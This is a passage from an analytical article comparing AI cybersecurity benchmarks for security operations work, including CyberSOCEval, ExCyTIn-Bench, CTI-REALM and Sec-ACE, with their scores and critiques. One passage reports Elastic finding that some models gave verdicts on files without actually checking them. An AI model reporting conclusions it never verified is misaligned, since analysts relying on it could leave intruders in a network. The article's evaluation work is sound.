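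Deason and colleagues make a more modest case for the format, and it is easier to defend. They argue that other people can repeat the test and that the scores rank models on basic security reasoning, which is reading technical evidence and drawing the right conclusions from it. A security team with twenty candidate models could reasonably use such a ranking to pick four or five for closer testing.

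The scores can overstate or understate how useful a model would be to defenders. The test gives the model the log, so a high score doesn't show that it would have opened the right one on its own. The test also makes the model take in a very long log all at once, while in a SOC it could search the log for the entries it needs, so a low score doesn't quite rule a model out.

### Objections from SentinelOne and Microsoft

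SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, reviewed four security benchmarks, including CyberSOCEval, and concluded that none measures what matters to defenders. Its main objection is that people choose the question and gather the evidence before the model starts. In a SOC, deciding what to ask and which data to pull is often the hardest part. In the sample question about invoice_scanner.exe, for instance, the model has to identify the function call that points to T1055.001, so the question already reveals that code injection is involved. An analyst would start with an alert about an unknown program and have to suspect injection before looking for it.

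SentinelLABS adds that a model taking the test never works through a queue of alerts, asks a follow-up question, or decides whether to stop or escalate. It can't reply that it needs to check something, and a wrong answer has no consequences. The scores also don't measure results that matter to an organization, such as how long its SOC takes to detect and contain an attack.

These points are mostly right, but a benchmark that tests only models can't measure how quickly a SOC contains an attack, because that depends on who is on shift and who is allowed to disconnect the payroll server. SentinelLABS also argues from the scores that models should be treated as assistants and not act alone. The advice is sensible, but without a human score for comparison, the scores don't support it well, corrected or not. A better reason for caution is that the test leaves out most of the decisions a model would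 face when working alone.

Microsoft made a similar objection when it promoted its own benchmark, ExCyTIn-Bench, in the autumn of 2025. It accurately described CyberSOCEval as a test of how models investigate "static evidence". It also argued that multiple-choice questions are susceptible to guesswork, but that point is weaker here because even a guesser with a good strategy would get only about 6% of CyberSOCEval's questions right.

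ExCyTIn-Bench is an agentic benchmark, meaning that the model has to find the evidence itself, using tools over many steps. It gets access to 57 tables of logs from a simulated company on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to SentinelOne, the logs cover 44 days and eight multistage attacks. The model queries the logs repeatedly, basing each query on earlier results, and then answers a question. It earns partial credit for correct steps along the way.

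In the original experiments, the average score was 0.249 out of 1 and the best was 0.368. Microsoft later reported 56.2% for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, and said that lower settings reduced performance by nearly 19%. That drop counts against SentinelLABS's broader claim that general reasoning doesn't carry over to security work. CyberSOCEval doesn't include a similar comparison of reasoning settings.

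Both critics sell security products, and Microsoft's include the monitoring tools that produced many of ExCyTIn-Bench's logs. A high score on that benchmark may therefore partly reflect familiarity with Microsoft's tables. SentinelLABS also complains that a single fictional company with clean logs and eight prepared attacks is still much more orderly than a real SOC.

### Hunting without a question

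The questions in ExCyTIn-Bench still indicate roughly what the model should look for. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the model no question. Its databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records were built from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed. The model must search a database with SQL, a standard query language, and submit the exact time of each malicious event. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a widely shared format.

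The researchers ran five models through 26 simulated campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for leaving it unsupervised in a SOC. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

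A run with 11 models followed within days, and none of them passed either, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). This time Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events but had a coverage score, the average share of the evidence it found for each tactic, of 0.46, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

The two figures can both be right if some tactics leave far more records than others. Suppose an attack leaves 10 records of one tactic and 1,000 of another. If a model flags 9 of the 10 and 20 of the 1,000, its average across the two tactics is 46%, but it has flagged only 2.9% of all the records.

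For a defender, the average per tactic is often the more useful figure, because an analyst with one solid sign of an intrusion can look for the rest. The 3.8% figure therefore understates how well the models did. Still, defenders shouldn't rely on a model to search for intrusions without an analyst if it misses more than half of the evidence for a typical tactic.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOCs, and Kumar is its founder and chief executive. Simbian says that LLMs need a "sophisticated harness" to defend a network, according to TechIntelPro's *Simbian benchmark finds frontier LLMs fail at cyber defense*. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, context and a plan of work. Simbian's products include a harness, so the company benefits when models fail without one. That interest is a reason to want someone else to run the same test, though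 it doesn't make the result wrong.

### From a threat report to a working rule

Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* is the agentic benchmark most similar to CyberSOCEval's threat-intelligence half. Both start from a published report about an attack, but in CTI-REALM the model has to write a rule that detects the attack in an organization's logs.

Microsoft chose 37 public reports whose attacks it could simulate. The model explores the resulting logs, tests and revises queries, and submits a rule. The score depends partly on whether the rule finds the simulated attack and partly on intermediate steps, such as naming the right ATT&CK technique. A SOC can use the scores for these steps to see where a model needs supervision. A model that understands reports but writes poor queries could still be useful to an analyst who writes queries well.

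On a set of 50 tasks, Claude models took the top three places with scores of 0.624 to 0.685 out of 1. Scores depended heavily on the system under attack, averaging 0.585 for Linux computers but only 0.282 for Azure's cloud infrastructure, where a model has to connect evidence from several sources. Microsoft later reported a substantial improvement with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but still recommends that people review any rule a model writes before a SOC relies on it.

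More reasoning did not always help in CTI-REALM. In each of three generations of GPT-5 models, the medium reasoning setting beat the high one, and Microsoft suspects that the models were overthinking. If the two settings were equally good, medium would still win all three comparisons one time in eight, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. On ExCyTIn-Bench, Microsoft found that GPT-5 did best with high reasoning. The best amount of reasoning probably varies with the task.

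CTI-REALM also shows that a test can be scored automatically without multiple-choice questions. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks across the internet, takes the same approach in its AI Cyber Index, which it launched on November 12, 2026, with 46 models. The models write rules to detect malicious network traffic and files, and list the evidence left by an attack. Software runs each answer against recorded data and compares the result with GreyNoise's labels.

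The index has 145 problems. If they were spread evenly over its three tasks, a score of 50% on one task would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GreyNoise also publishes refusal rates, time and cost. Refusals matter to defenders because a request to analyze an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

### Results for current models

Cisco's AI research group released a larger benchmark on December 2. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes its tasks, in which agents attack systems, investigate intrusions and repair vulnerable software. The model gets an isolated workspace with files and command-line tools, and has to work out an answer it doesn't already know.

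The defensive part has 325 questions across 37 scenarios. They involve Windows logs, phishing campaigns and Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organizations use to manage accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 76.6%, according to *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026). On questions about hunting for threats in Windows logs, the highest score was 64.3%.

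These scores suggest that late-2026 models can do a good deal of investigative work when given a specific question. The 76.6% score on 325 questions has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, and probably somewhat more because many questions share a scenario. Cisco also sells security products, but unlike Simbian, it did not test its models against a minimum standard for working unsupervised.

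OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored highest on attack but not on defense. Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, mostly because their providers refused such tasks or didn't offer the model for them. Yang and Karbasi point out that those ten have seven of the eight best defense scores. A SOC that chose a model by its hacking results would therefore overlook most of the best models for defense.

### Why the results differ so widely

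The models improved between April and December, but the tests behind the 3.8% in April and the 76.6% in December differ too much to show by how much. The two scores therefore don't establish that AI learned to investigate attacks in those eight months.

Simbian's own results illustrate the problem. In an earlier test, models including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 completed 61–67% of the tasks in investigating an alert, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 later found about 4% of malicious events. The older models had an advantage because Simbian's software divided each investigation into clearly defined tasks for them, while Opus 4.6 had to plan the whole hunt itself. The two tests were also scored differently.

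Tools and instructions also affect scores on the same task. When Microsoft removed CTI-REALM's threat-intelligence tools, every model's score fell, by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it gave a smaller model human-written tips, the model closed about a third of the gap to a much larger one. An agent's score therefore partly reflects the work of whoever set it up, and a SOC with a different setup may get quite different results.

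Scoring rules can matter as much. Elastic, which sells monitoring software to SOCs, tests models with 21 requests about a simulated intrusion. One requires the model to find out whether a file is malicious by looking it up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Elastic records every step, and a model that gives a plausible answer without using the required tools can score at most 6 out of 10.

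This rule catches a mistake that is hard to see from final answers alone. Elastic found that some models gave a verdict on a file without checking it. An analyst who trusted such a verdict could let an intruder stay in the network.

Elastic's test also covers escalation, which SentinelLABS found lacking in earlier benchmarks. The model can open a case, find out who is on call and create a chat channel for the incident. But every request involves a real intrusion, so a model that always escalated would never raise a false alarm. The malware half of CyberSOCEval has the same weakness. A SOC also needs to know how a model handles harmless alerts, which can take up much of an analyst's day.

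Elastic also found that models ranked differently on different tasks. Some reasoned well about where to hunt but were mediocre at using the right tools in the right order. This makes it doubtful that a ranking based on reading reports would hold for triage or containment.

CyberSOCEval gives models the evidence, which could make their scores higher than their results in an investigation, but it also marks answers strictly, which could make the scores lower. To find out, researchers would need to run the same models on CyberSOCEval and an agentic test, using the same tools and settings for both.

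### Evidence from working SOCs

All of these benchmarks measure models, but an organization wants to know whether using one would help its SOC catch more attacks or stop them sooner. There is much less evidence about that, and some of it comes from companies describing their own products. For example, according to TechIntelPro, Simbian says its approach achieves 95% accuracy in customers' live environments.

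An accuracy figure like this means little unless the reader knows how many of the alerts were real attacks. If 950 of 1,000 alerts are false alarms, a program that closes every alert is 95% accurate and misses all 50 attacks. A buyer should ask what share of real attacks the system caught and how many harmless alerts it escalated.

Microsoft uses ExCyTIn-Bench to look for weaknesses in its own security products and to choose models for particular features. This shows that the company finds such tests useful for development, but not that the products shorten attacks on customers. Oniagbi's thesis on triage came closer to measuring practical benefit, but only in an artificial lab.

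A higher benchmark score may also have little effect on a SOC's overall speed. Suppose an incident takes an hour to handle, and ten minutes of that go to reading a detonation report. A model that halves the reading time saves five minutes, or about 8%. If the rest of the hour goes to waiting for permission to disconnect a computer, even a model with a perfect score on CyberSOCEval would save little time. The savings would be larger in a SOC where reports pile up because nobody can read them.

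Measuring directly how much AI helps defenders would take an experiment with people. Meta ran one for CyberSecEval 3, an earlier benchmark in the series, but it tested help with attacks. Novices got further in hacking challenges with help from Llama 3 405B, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. SentinelOne notes that the study was expensive and hard to repeat at scale, which helps explain why benchmark makers prefer questions that a program can grade.

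A similar trial for defense could randomly assign incoming alerts to analysts with or without an AI assistant. Researchers would compare how long each group took, how many real attacks it missed and how often it needlessly disconnected a computer. Because real attacks are rare, the trial would have to run for a long time or include simulated attacks that the analysts weren't told about.
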